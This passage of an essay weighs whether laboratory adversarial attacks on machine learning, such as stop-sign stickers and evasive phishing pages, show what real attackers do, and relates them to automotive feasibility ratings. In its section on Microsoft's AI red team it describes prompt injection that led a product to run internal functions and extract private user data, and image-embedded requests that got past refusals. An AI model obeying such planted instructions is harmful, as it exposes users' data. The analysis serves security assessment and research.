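# Do laboratory attacks on machine learning show what real attackers can do?

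## Adversarial attacks and how their feasibility is rated

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Researchers have published thousands of ways to make one, for uses including image recognition, spam filtering and malware detection. Engineers who assess a product's safety and security have to decide how much of this research applies to their product. They usually express this as an attack feasibility rating, a graded judgement of how easily someone could carry out the attack.

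The best-known case is an attack on a stop sign. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) stuck two printed rectangles on a real stop sign and filmed it as they moved closer, from 30 feet away until the sign left the picture. They ran the video through YOLO v2, an object detector (a neural network that draws a box around each object in a scene and labels it). YOLO v2 missed the sign in 210 of 247 frames indoors (85.0%) and 146 of 230 outdoors (63.5%).

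Suppose a risk analyst at a car maker reads this, and the company's cars use a neural network to detect stop signs in camera images. What should the analyst conclude?

The 85% success rate that Eykholt and colleagues report is weaker evidence about real attacks than it appears. They attacked the detector in isolation, and they call the effect on a full control pipeline an open question. Their figure is a model-level success rate, the share of inputs or video frames on which the model alone errs. The analyst needs the system-level success rate, the share of trials in which the whole product does what the attacker wants, which here means driving through the junction. A smaller gap is that a car at 30 miles an hour covers 30 feet in about 0.7 seconds, so the video corresponds to the very end of an approach, when the car should already be braking. The results tables also have no row for an unaltered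 sign filmed the same way, which would have required only one more video. The stickers probably caused most of the misses, but without that control a reader can't tell how many.

Dismissing the paper would be just as wrong. Nine months earlier, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) had reported that an earlier set of adversarial stop signs failed against two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. The earlier attack targeted a classifier, which receives a picture already cropped to the sign. A detector has to find the sign first, at whatever size and angle it appears, and the 2017 paper reasonably argued that this likely makes adversarial patterns hard to build. By the following July, Eykholt and colleagues had a pattern that worked on YOLO v2, so an analyst who had ruled out such attacks because of the negative result would have had to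 reconsider.

### How researchers compute the change

A model has parameters $\theta$, and training adjusts them to make a loss $J$ small, where $J$ measures how wrong the output $f_\theta(x)$ is for an input $x$ with the correct label $y$. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input, in whatever direction makes the loss large:

$$\max_{\delta}\; J\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

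Here $\delta$ is the perturbation (the change to the input), $\varepsilon$ is the bound on its size, and the subscript $p$ specifies the measure of size. With $p=\infty$, the size is the largest change to any single pixel, so if brightness runs from 0 to 255 and $\varepsilon$ is 8, the attacker may shift every pixel by up to 8 steps. The bound is a proxy for whether a person would notice the change.

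A gradient-based attack solves this with the model's own derivatives, which give, for every pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Write $J(x)$ for the loss at $x$. For small changes it behaves roughly like a straight line:

$$J(x+\delta) \approx J(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x J(x)$$

With $p=\infty$, the right-hand side is largest when each pixel moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, so $\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x))$. Computing $\delta$ takes one backward pass through the network. Stronger versions of the attack take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each, and clip the total change to within $\varepsilon$.

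A sticker on a sign is a somewhat different problem. The attacker can't touch the pixels of the sky, but can change the sign quite visibly, as long as passers-by take the change for graffiti. So Eykholt and colleagues dropped the hard bound and minimised a sum of penalties instead. In simpler notation than theirs:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \Big[\, \lambda\, V(\delta) + C(\delta) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(x_i + T_i(\delta)\big) \Big]$$

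The pattern $\delta$ may fill only the two rectangles. $V$ is the pattern's total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Penalising it keeps the pattern smooth, because pixelated patterns stopped working at a distance, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. $C$ penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The last term averages over $n$ images $x_i$ of the sign because, in early trials, the attack failed as soon as the sign left its original place in the picture. $T_i$ moves and rotates the pattern to match each image.

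$D$ is the highest probability that the detector assigns to the label "stop sign" in any box. YOLO v2 divides the picture into a 19 by 19 grid with five candidate boxes per cell, for a total of 1,805 boxes. The attack has to lower the probability in all of them, since a high probability in one box is enough for a detection.

### What the attacker has to know

Computing those derivatives requires having the model itself. How an attacker would get it is part of the threat model, which is the set of stated assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and means. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model fully, as Eykholt and colleagues knew YOLO v2. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the model's internals.

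One black-box method is to send the target many inputs and observe its outputs. Another is a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes an adversarial example on a surrogate model they can inspect, then uses it on the hidden target in the hope that both models make the same mistake. Eykholt and colleagues tried this with YOLO v2 as the surrogate and Faster R-CNN as the target. They also tested a printed poster that covers the whole sign, which gives the attacker more surface to alter.

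| Share of frames in which the detector missed the sign | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, indoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 (white-box) | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer) | 85.9% | 40.2% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The indoor poster's success rate did not drop in the transfer. The rate for the outdoor stickers, the version closest to what a vandal might do, fell from 63.5% to 18.9%. Even 18.9% may overstate the attack's effect, because the Faster R-CNN program reported an object only above 80% confidence, compared with a default of 25% for YOLO v2, and a higher threshold produces more misses with or without stickers.

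A threat model also has to specify which part of the system the attacker can change. Most early work assumed the attacker could change any pixel of the digital image. Eykholt and colleagues point out that, for a car, this amounts to assuming the attacker controls the camera. They limited their own attacks to changes in the physical world in front of the camera.

### Feasibility and severity in a risk assessment

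Car makers do this kind of analysis, called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), under ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 automotive cybersecurity standard. UN Regulation No. 155 requires a risk assessment of the vehicle for type approval (Breier and Hou, 2026, *Automotive Hardware Attacks*).

The analyst lists the assets, meaning whatever in the vehicle has value and needs protection. For each one, the analyst records a damage scenario (the car fails to stop and hits another) and a threat scenario that could cause it (someone corrupts the car's detection of signs). The damage scenario gets an impact rating, from negligible to severe, in each of four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. The analyst then works out the attack paths, the sequences of steps that would carry out the threat, and rates the feasibility of each as very low, low, medium or high. Where several paths lead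 to the same threat, the standard suggests using the rating of the most feasible one.

The impact rating links security analysis to safety engineering. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023) note in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* that the rating's safety category has to come from ISO 26262, the standard safety engineers already use for faults and breakdowns. They also describe EVITA, an earlier European project whose method adds a score for controllability, meaning how well the driver could still avoid the accident. That score would matter for the stop sign, since a driver who is watching the road can brake even if the camera misses the sign.

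The other half of the calculation differs from safety practice. A safety engineer can estimate how often a part will fail, but security analysts don't estimate how often an attack will happen. *Attack Feasibility*, a glossary entry from the software vendor itemis, explains that "attackers don't roll dice" but take the path that requires the fewest resources, so analysts rate the resources an attack would require.

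Impact and feasibility combine into a risk value from 1 to 5. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE* (Mairaj ud din and Ahmed, 2026) applies the standard's example matrix, in which a severe impact gives 5 if feasibility is high and 3 if it is low. Breier and Hou add that a severe impact with very low feasibility gives 2. A missed stop sign can kill people, so the impact is hardly in dispute. People argue about the feasibility rating because it determines whether the risk is 5 or 2.

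### The attack-potential scale

ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't prescribe a way to rate feasibility, but it offers three examples. One considers only the attacker's distance, so an attack over a network rates high and one that needs physical access rates very low. Another uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used scheme for rating software flaws. Breier and Hou work through its formula to show that it too can never rate a physical attack above very low. Neither method suits a sticker attack well, because the attacker touches the sign but not the car, and the rating depends on whether that counts as physical access.

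The remaining approach scores attack potential, the effort that an attack needs. It comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a manual for people who evaluate the security of IT products. The same text is free to read as Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022); atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024) confirms that the two share their content. The analyst picks a level for each of five factors and adds up the points. These are the values in ISO/SAE 21434:

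| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day 0; up to 1 week 1; up to 1 month 4; up to 6 months 17; more than 6 months 19 |
| Specialist expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

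Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and mounting it. Expertise means general skill in the field, while knowledge of the item means information about the particular product, so a white-box assumption is rated under the latter. Knowing a public detector's weights adds 0 points, while knowing a car maker's secret weights might add 7 or 11. The window of opportunity is easy if the attacker needs access for less than a day and fewer than ten samples of the product, and difficult if the attack needs at least a month or a hundred samples. Common Criteria classes hundreds of PCs linked over the internet as specialised equipment, and reserves "bespoke" for equipment that is specially built, very expensive or under controlled distribution.

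The sum then falls into a band:

| Sum | Attack potential needed (ISO/IEC 18045) | Attack feasibility (ISO/SAE 21434) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | High |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | High |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Medium |
| 20–24 | High | Low |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | Very low |

The two right-hand columns run in opposite directions, which trips people up. An attack that needs *high* attack potential has *low* feasibility.

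Secondary accounts of the scale disagree on the score for an elapsed time of up to six months. Abouelnaga and Jakobs give 10 points, while Breier and Hou, who reproduce the example values of ISO/SAE 21434, give 17. The correct value is 17, which is also the score in the Common Criteria text. That text gives 10 for up to *three* months, which may be the source of the error. Because the medium band is only six points wide, the seven-point difference can move an attack's rating from low to high. For example, an attack that needs six months and a proficient attacker, with everything else at zero, sums to 20 and rates low, but with the wrong value it sums to 13 and rates high.

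The correct table is also odd in how it scores elapsed time. Common Criteria scores it month by month (7 points for up to two months, 10 for three, 13 for four), but ISO/SAE 21434 leaves those steps out. Five weeks of work therefore scores 7 points on the original Common Criteria scale and 17 on the automotive one. If an attack took a research group "a month or two", its rating may depend on which of the two it was.

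Common Criteria states that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting to the technology. ISO/IEC (2024) put a draft revision of the manual to a vote from August to November 2024, so it's worth checking which edition applies. Breier and Hou cite two stronger criticisms from within the car industry. Greiner and colleagues found that the approach gives inconsistent results that often don't match reality, and that analysts understand the window of opportunity in very different ways. Schröder and Breier studied machine-learning models in automated driving and concluded that no single value can express the attacker's effort.

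Breier and Hou criticize ISO/SAE 21434 for not distinguishing between carrying out an attack for the first time and repeating it. The first attacker may need months of exploration, while a follower needs only the publication and the same equipment. Smart card evaluators do make this distinction, and in one of Breier and Hou's hardware examples it raises the attack's feasibility rating from very low to high. A paper about an attack can therefore make the attack easier, as well as provide evidence that it works.

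### Possibility, effort and likelihood

Arguments about whether adversarial examples are a "real" threat tend to conflate three questions: whether an attack is possible, how much effort it takes, and whether anyone will carry it out. The effort required doesn't determine whether anyone will do it. An attack that a layman could mount in an afternoon with a home printer scores close to 0 for effort, so its feasibility is rated high even if nobody wants its effect. An attack that takes a team of experts a year has a very low feasibility rating, but a government might still pay for it.

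The scale measures the effort an attack requires, not its likelihood. Common Criteria ties attack potential to the effort required to create an attack and show that it works on the product. The manual discusses motivation but gives it no points, because one can hardly derive a probability of attack from it except at the extremes. Abouelnaga and Jakobs correctly define the four feasibility levels by effort, but then call the result the "likelihood" of the attack path when they calculate risk. A manager who reads "high" in that column will naturally expect an attack.

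Common Criteria scores an attack path only if it can work in the product's real surroundings. Evaluators are also asked to consider how hard it would be to expand a partial result into a useful attack. For example, if an experiment recovers a few bits of a secret key, the evaluator still has to work out how an attacker would get the rest. A sticker that defeats a detector tested on its own looks like a similar partial result. According to the manual, sometimes the only way to judge this difficulty is to perform the whole attack and then rate it by the resources it took.

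The score also leaves out an attack's success rate and whether the vehicle's defences detect it. The table has no row for an attack that works one time in five, and the evaluator can argue for a different rating only when an attack relies on unlikely chance. Mairaj ud din and Ahmed simulated several attacks on a car's lane-keeping system and found that the standard arithmetic gave five of them the same maximum risk value, although the intrusion detectors almost never noticed one and at least one monitor caught each of the other four.

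The evidence on the three questions also comes in different kinds. Laboratory results, like the stop-sign videos, show that an attack works on a model or component under conditions the researcher chose. They are evidence that the attack is possible, but only for the part tested. They are also evidence of the effort involved if the paper reports how long the work took and what it needed.

A field demonstration is an attack that researchers carried out on a deployed product, without malice. Breier and Hou list many examples from outside machine learning that involve cars. Researchers have recovered the keys of keyless-entry systems, copied the firmware out of production control units, and compromised every computing subsystem of a connected electric vehicle. A field demonstration shows that an attack on that product is possible, and the researchers' time and equipment give an upper limit on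 the effort required, but it doesn't show whether anyone else would make that effort.

Only observed attacks, meaning those that someone carried out for their effect and others recorded, are direct evidence of how likely an attack is. Mairaj ud din and Ahmed mention documented car thefts in which thieves used cheap devices to inject messages into the CAN bus, the network that connects a car's control units. The thefts involved no machine learning, but they show that thieves were willing to use this method.

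The more capable the attacker a product claims to withstand, the more of the research literature its evaluator has to read. At the two lowest of the five levels of vulnerability analysis in Common Criteria, evaluators can rely on security mailing lists and published bulletins. From the third level up, they also have to search conference papers and university theses. An evaluator would therefore have to read the stop-sign paper only if the product claims to withstand a fairly capable attacker.

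## What attackers were seen to do against phishing and spam detectors

Phishing and spam detectors are a good place to look for real attacks, because criminals try to get past them every day. Phishers build web pages that imitate those of banks or shops to collect passwords, and security companies use machine learning to recognise these pages. If gradient-based attacks are worth using anywhere, one would expect criminals to use them here.

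Critics of adversarial-example research say that attackers use much simpler methods. Their main source is Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a position paper with three case studies and a literature review. Four of its six authors worked in industry, at Meta, Norton and Robust Intelligence, and could look at systems that academics rarely see. The idea followed a July 2022 seminar where, according to their conference slides, people from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess".

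### Which attacker the research assumes

The critics' argument predates these data. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined papers that proposed defences and asked what attacker the defences would stop. In well over fifty papers, the attacker is given a random input from the data and can change it only within a bound $\varepsilon$, often meant to keep the change invisible.

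Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real attacker who needs the change to be invisible and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but the viewers want to see it and will put up with obvious cropping. A spammer composes an image from scratch, so there is no original for it to resemble. Both have far more freedom than a limit to invisible changes allows, and a defence that works only within that limit won't stop them. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence of the time for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by altering only the background around each digit. The defended model's robustness fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, with a median of six queries and no access to the model's internals.

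They also asked whether the attacker needs to alter an input at all. In what they call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. This works on any model that makes mistakes, and several published defences made it easier by raising the error rate on ordinary inputs. They also suggested that an attacker could knock the stop sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

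This criticism applies much more strongly to invisible changes than to gradients. An attacker who doesn't mind a visible change can still use gradients to design it, as Eykholt and colleagues did with their stickers. Gilmer and colleagues had no systematic data on attackers either, and they describe their scenarios as a first, cursory step. Apruzzese and colleagues later collected such data.

### The uncertain pages of a phishing detector

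The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, held over 1,600 reports in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned 2 results, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned 6. In 2020, the consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples. These results don't support that prediction, but the search would have missed reports that described such attacks in other words.

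The more informative evidence came from an unnamed security company. Its detector runs several image classifiers on a screenshot of a web page to do different tasks, such as identifying the logo or finding a login form. Together, the classifiers produce a confidence score for phishing. The detector automatically blocks or allows pages based on this score and sends uncertain cases to human analysts.

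In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at the 40 domains that phishers targeted most, and started from 9,174 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. Two of them went through the screenshots looking for possible adversarial examples, and stopped when they had found 100, after about 4,600 pages. The other pages had confused the detector because they were unlike anything in its training data, for instance in showing a new logo.

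The 100 pages contained these tricks, often more than one to a page:

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in an altered style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicate forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

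Many of these methods disrupt optical character recognition, the software that reads text in images. Blurring or cropping a logo keeps the software from reading the company's name, and phishers have used such methods for decades. Some of the cruder pages may just be careless work, since a missing logo doesn't prove that the phisher was trying to evade a detector. But if a phisher did alter a page to fool the model, the page is an adversarial example, however crude the change. The study therefore probably did find adversarial examples in use, but it found no sign that attackers had used gradients to make them.

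### What a hundred pages can establish

How strong is that negative result? Suppose that the 100 pages were a random sample of all evasive phishing pages, and that an expert could recognise a gradient-based attack by looking at it. If a fraction $p$ of all evasive pages came from gradient-based attacks, the chance of finding none in a sample of $n$ would be

$$(1-p)^n$$

With $n = 100$, the chance of finding none drops to 5% when $p$ is about 0.03. Finding none would therefore put an upper bound of about 3% on the share of gradient-based pages, with 95% confidence. It would not show that the share is zero, because a sample of this size would contain none 37% of the time even if the true share were 1 in 100.

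Experts can't reliably recognise these attacks by eye. A phisher could use an optimiser to choose how far to blur a logo, and the result might look like any other blurred logo. If the reviewers would recognise only a fraction $s$ of gradient-based pages, the bound rises to roughly $3\%/s$, or 6% if they would spot half and 30% if they would spot one in ten. Apruzzese and colleagues write that they "cannot make such claims with certainty", because the only sure way to find out how someone made a page is to ask the attacker. They end the paper by saying that perhaps real attackers do compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it yet".

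A bigger problem is that the sample contains only pages on which the detector was uncertain. A fully successful gradient-based attack could leave the detector confident that a page was harmless, and the system would then have allowed the page automatically instead of sending it to the analysts' queue. Searching the queue could still have found weaker attacks, such as a transfer attack that only half worked. But a better test would have taken pages that the detector confidently passed and that someone later reported as phishing, and looked for the cause of each mistake.

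The sample is narrower still because the 100 pages are the first in the queue that looked suspicious to two people, who left half of it unopened. A page with a perturbation too small to see might not have looked suspicious to them. In addition, the 40 most targeted domains attract mass phishing, whereas an attacker who spends weeks on one valuable victim may well imitate the login page of that victim's employer, which is unlikely to be among the 40.

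Phishers do blur logos and misspell words, and a commercial detector does have trouble with the results, whatever else may have got through unseen. Apruzzese and colleagues rely on an economic argument to get from this evidence to their title's claim that real attackers don't compute gradients. They argue that since simple tricks work, it is reasonable to conclude that an attacker would choose them over methods that need more resources.

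Even if real attackers don't compute gradients, they can still optimise. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to the claim by modelling an attacker who tries random changes and keeps whichever one helps most. The search is otherwise much like a gradient-based one. But it needs feedback, which the phishers studied here would have had trouble getting. To learn whether the detector had caught a phishing page, a phisher would have to subscribe to the company's product, open the page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist.

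### Facebook's spam defences

Facebook also makes it hard for attackers to get feedback. Apruzzese and colleagues describe its spam defence as a funnel of four layers. The first detects automation, such as bots and scripts. The second checks for illegitimate access, such as through a fake account or a stolen access token. The third looks for unusual activity, such as an account that acts too fast or connects to other people in odd ways. Only the fourth examines the content itself, using deep-learning classifiers for things like nudity and hate speech. These are the models that researchers usually attack.

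A spammer has to get past all four layers. The first is designed to stop behaviour such as sending many queries in a short time, which some black-box attacks do. Spammers typically can't tell which layer blocked them, and Facebook's response varies. It may ban the account, remove the post, show a CAPTCHA or wait and see. Fooling the content classifier may therefore gain a spammer nothing if another layer blocks them.

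This description comes from people who know the system, but Apruzzese and colleagues give no figures for how many spammers each layer stops or what the spammers tried. The case study is therefore better evidence of the obstacles spammers face than of how they behave.

One of the paper's reviewers objected that a person who uploads a single bad image looks much like millions of ordinary users. The authors agreed that careful, low-volume spammers are harder to detect, but expect them to be rare because one spam post earns almost nothing. That reasoning applies to spammers who want money, but Gilmer and colleagues had described an attacker who wants to get intimate images of one particular person past a filter. This attacker needs only one upload to get through, and may do it by hand from a real account. The first three layers would then offer little protection, and the robustness of the content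 classifier would matter a great deal.

### The 2021 evasion contest

For evidence on effort, Apruzzese and colleagues turned to the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC), which security practitioners organise. In 2021 its phishing track gave contestants the HTML code of ten phishing pages. They had to change the code so that each page looked the same in a browser but seven detectors all rated its probability of being phishing below 0.1. They had 42 days and could query the detectors as often as they liked, but among teams with equal scores, the one with the fewest queries won. Four teams achieved all 70 evasions:

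| Place | Queries | Day of last submission | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | 42 | Two Kaspersky scientists, using domain expertise |
| 2nd | 343 | 41 | Unknown |
| 3rd | 608 | 12 | One person, using domain expertise |
| 4th | 9,982 | 42 | Probably automated |

Researchers often judge an attack by how many queries it needs, and the Kaspersky team did best by that measure. The person in third place did best on time, finishing alone in 12 days. Apruzzese and colleagues say the winners took eight times as much time, but their 84 person-days are seven times 12. These figures count calendar days, and the organisers' logs don't record how many hours anyone worked. The winners reported a wait-and-see approach and submitted nothing until day 31.

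Differences like this can change a feasibility rating. On the ISO/SAE 21434 scale, the 12 days of work in the third-place account score 4 points, and the 42 days in the winners' account score 17. Adding 6 points for an expert and none for the other factors brings the totals to 10 and 23. An analyst would therefore rate the attack's feasibility high after reading only the third-place account, but low after reading only the winners'.

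The contest is weaker evidence that expertise beats optimisation. The winners say they first considered replicating the detectors by querying them at length to build surrogate models, but dropped the idea when they saw how few queries the leading team had used. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt parts of this story because the dates don't fit, but they accept that the winners might have replicated the detectors if the leaderboard had been hidden. So the scoring rule discouraged the more algorithmic approach. Real phishers aren't ranked on how few queries they use, and where they can send a detector thousands of queries, the fourth-place method may be the easiest of all, since it probably took little human effort.

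The 2020 malware contest is a cleaner example for the critics. Contestants had to get 50 malicious Windows programs past a set of detectors without changing what the programs did. The winners hid each one inside another program, and all 50 then evaded every detector, including the winner of the contest's defence round, which stopped 77% of all the malware that contestants submitted. The winners knew of complex techniques for generating adversarial examples but said that known, simple ones were enough.

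### What the papers studied

Apruzzese and colleagues also checked how closely published research resembles these systems. They reviewed all 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021, and found 88 about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Of the 88, 78 considered only deep learning. Images were the test data in 63%, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Economics went unmentioned in 27%. Only 3 papers gave a cost in money, according to the team's slides, and those figures covered expenses but not people's time.

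The review was careful (two authors read each paper independently), and it documents a real mismatch between what researchers test and what security companies run. It provides no evidence about what attackers do, because its counts would be the same whether or not criminals computed gradients. It also covers only security conferences, although much of the research on adversarial examples appears at machine-learning conferences.

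A fifth of the 88 papers reviewed, or about 18, ran experiments on real machine-learning systems, which gives some support to the view that laboratory attacks show what real attackers can do. An engineer would most want to read these papers, but an average over all 88 hides them.

For a feasibility rating, the unreported effort and resources behind an attack matter more than the choice of images, because a paper that reports only the number of queries leaves most of the attack-potential factors blank. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that researchers estimate how long the attack's code took to write, for example from the history of its repository. They admit that this estimate is imperfect, but it would be more than most papers provide now.

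### Research on how models fail

Many researchers would reply that they never claimed to describe a threat. Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce a Twitter exchange from July 2022 in which the two sides talk past each other. Joshua Saxe, chief scientist of the AI group at the security company Sophos, began it by explaining why adversarial examples weren't a first priority there. His colleague Konstantin Berlin added that plenty of more common attacks already got past detectors. He bet that Sophos would block most of the published attacks within a few hours if someone used them at scale. In his view, building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable mark on them takes more resources than the optimisation.

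Battista Biggio, a longtime researcher in the field, answered that his group wanted to show that deep-learning models which read a file's raw bytes are much less secure than they should be. He said they had never thought of bypassing a real antivirus pipeline. He also thought an automated search over realistic changes to a file could find blind spots in more complex systems.

The history of the field supports Biggio's side. Gilmer and colleagues recount that the first observations of small perturbations that fool neural networks had no security motive. Ian Goodfellow, one of their co-authors, who helped start this line of work, had meant the version with bounded perturbations as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. In a footnote, he defends research on small perturbations as basic research that may later matter for security. Apruzzese and colleagues mostly agree. They consider it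 appropriate for researchers to assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, and they state on their conference poster that past papers, taken individually, are all correct.

This is a good defence of papers that make no claims about attackers, but many papers do make such claims. Gilmer and colleagues quote one that calls small perturbations a "major security concern in real-world applications". A paper that says this should explain who would carry out the attack and why they wouldn't do something easier.

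Cryptographers have long distinguished theoretical weaknesses from practical threats. They call an algorithm broken once someone finds an attack more efficient than trying every key. Schneier (2023), in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, points out that such an algorithm is often still usable, because breaking the mathematics repeatedly is much harder than breaking into the computer that runs it. He argues that machine learning is similar, and that a model someone could steal through carefully chosen queries is more vulnerable to a thief who hacks into the computer that stores it.

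### Microsoft's red team

The critics' view has since appeared in work on generative AI. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's AI products to find their weaknesses. By October 2024 the team had carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 products. One of the paper's eight lessons is "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system".

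They give two main reasons. Gradient-based methods take a lot of computation and typically require full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't provide. The model is also usually only one part of a larger system, and attacks that combine several weaknesses tend to work best. In one operation, the team used prompts in a language with little training data to find a product's internal Python functions. They then planted instructions in content the model would read, which made it write a script to run those functions, and they ran the script to extract private user data. They wrote all the prompts by hand. In another operation, a model that usually refused harmful requests typed as text often complied when the team put the same kind of request on an image.

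These are demonstrations by professionals, not observed attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better, but they report no success rates that would allow a comparison. Their advice is also somewhat circular. They recommend prioritising simple techniques because real adversaries are more likely to try them, and a team that follows this advice will mostly record successes with simple techniques. The closest they come to observed behaviour is the remark that handmade jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) circulate much more widely on online forums than ones gradient-based methods produce, but they don't say how they measured this.

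Their account of the phishing study is also too strong. They describe the 100 pages as having "successfully evaded" the classifier, but the detector had marked every one as uncertain and referred it for a human check. Readers who know the study only from this summary would think it had examined the attacks that got through, but its sample was likely to miss those.

By 2026 the argument had appeared in work on network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and co-authors as saying there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients to evade such a detector. The paper uses this to help argue against resource-intensive defences. Its better reason is that outsiders can't see a deployed model's gradients and operators don't design these detectors for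 outsiders to query. An engineer can check whether this is true of a particular product and use the answer directly in the feasibility rating.

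## From a fooled model to a fooled vehicle

Like the phishing detector, the model that reads traffic signs in a car is one part of a larger system. Published success rates mostly describe the model alone. To cause harm on the road, an adversarial pattern has to work first as a digital image and then as a printed object in front of a real camera, and it has to work on a model that the attacker has probably never inspected. It then has to change the output of the driving function, such as the speed limit on the dashboard, and that output has to make the vehicle or its driver do something dangerous. An attack can lose most of its strength at any of these steps, although the driving function can also make some attacks stronger.

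### The 2017 dispute over printed signs

Researchers argued in 2017 about how well attacks still work after printing. In July, a sceptical group at the University of Illinois published *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017). They photographed stop signs from a car and altered the photos with three gradient-based methods. YOLO detected 30% of the original signs but none of those altered by the method that takes many small gradient steps. The group then printed cropped versions on A4 paper and photographed the prints. From half a metre away, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of the altered ones. From 1.5 metres, it detected 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect.

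Their explanation was that a camera with a fixed resolution can't pick up a fine pattern from far away. This is plausible, but YOLO missed 72% of the *unaltered* prints at 1.5 metres, so the attack had few detections to prevent. Distance didn't always weaken the attacks, either. One of the patterns they computed against a traffic-sign classifier worked much better from 1.5 metres than from half a metre.

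They had computed each pattern for one fixed picture. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), released the same month, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues optimised patterns over many views. Black and white stickers on a real stop sign misled their classifier in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of frames from a moving vehicle.

The sceptics answered in October with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, which reported that these altered signs failed to fool detectors. They argued that the signs had fooled the classifier because its pictures were closely cropped, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector draws its box loosely, so the pattern's size and position inside the box keep changing. The sceptics claimed only that nobody had shown detectors to be vulnerable, not that detectors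 were immune.

That held for two months. In December, three of the four sceptics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, built a stop sign that fooled one. They computed three patterns from videos of stop signs, then tested each pattern twice, by inserting it into videos digitally and by sticking a print of it onto a real sign:

| Frames in which Faster R-CNN detected the sign | Digital | Printed | Unaltered sign nearby |
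|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | 1 of 110 | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| Pattern 2 | 10 of 110 | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Pattern 3, the most extreme | 1 of 40 | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

All three patterns worked digitally, but only the third had a clear effect in print, where it halved the detection rate. The unaltered sign was smaller (20 inches across instead of 30), which made it harder to detect, so the comparison probably understates the attack's effect.

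Also in December, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues announced stickers that fooled YOLO v2 (*Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, 2017). They described the attack fully in 2018. In their video, YOLO detected the sign only when the camera was close, which they said was likely too late to brake safely. The sceptics' data show a similar pattern, with Faster R-CNN detecting even their most extreme sign in 56 of 69 frames at the nearest distance.

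The sceptics were right that the first stickers didn't fool detectors and that digital results are a poor guide to printed ones. But the claim in the title of their July paper later proved too strong.

Some researchers still test classifiers in much the same way. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports a white-box success rate of close to 80% for patches around the edge of a traffic sign, using prints on A4 paper. It also tested unaltered prints, a control that the 2018 stop-sign tests lacked, and the models classified all of them correctly. But the October 2017 objection also applies here, because a car doesn't use a classifier of cropped signs.

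### What a pattern loses on an unknown model

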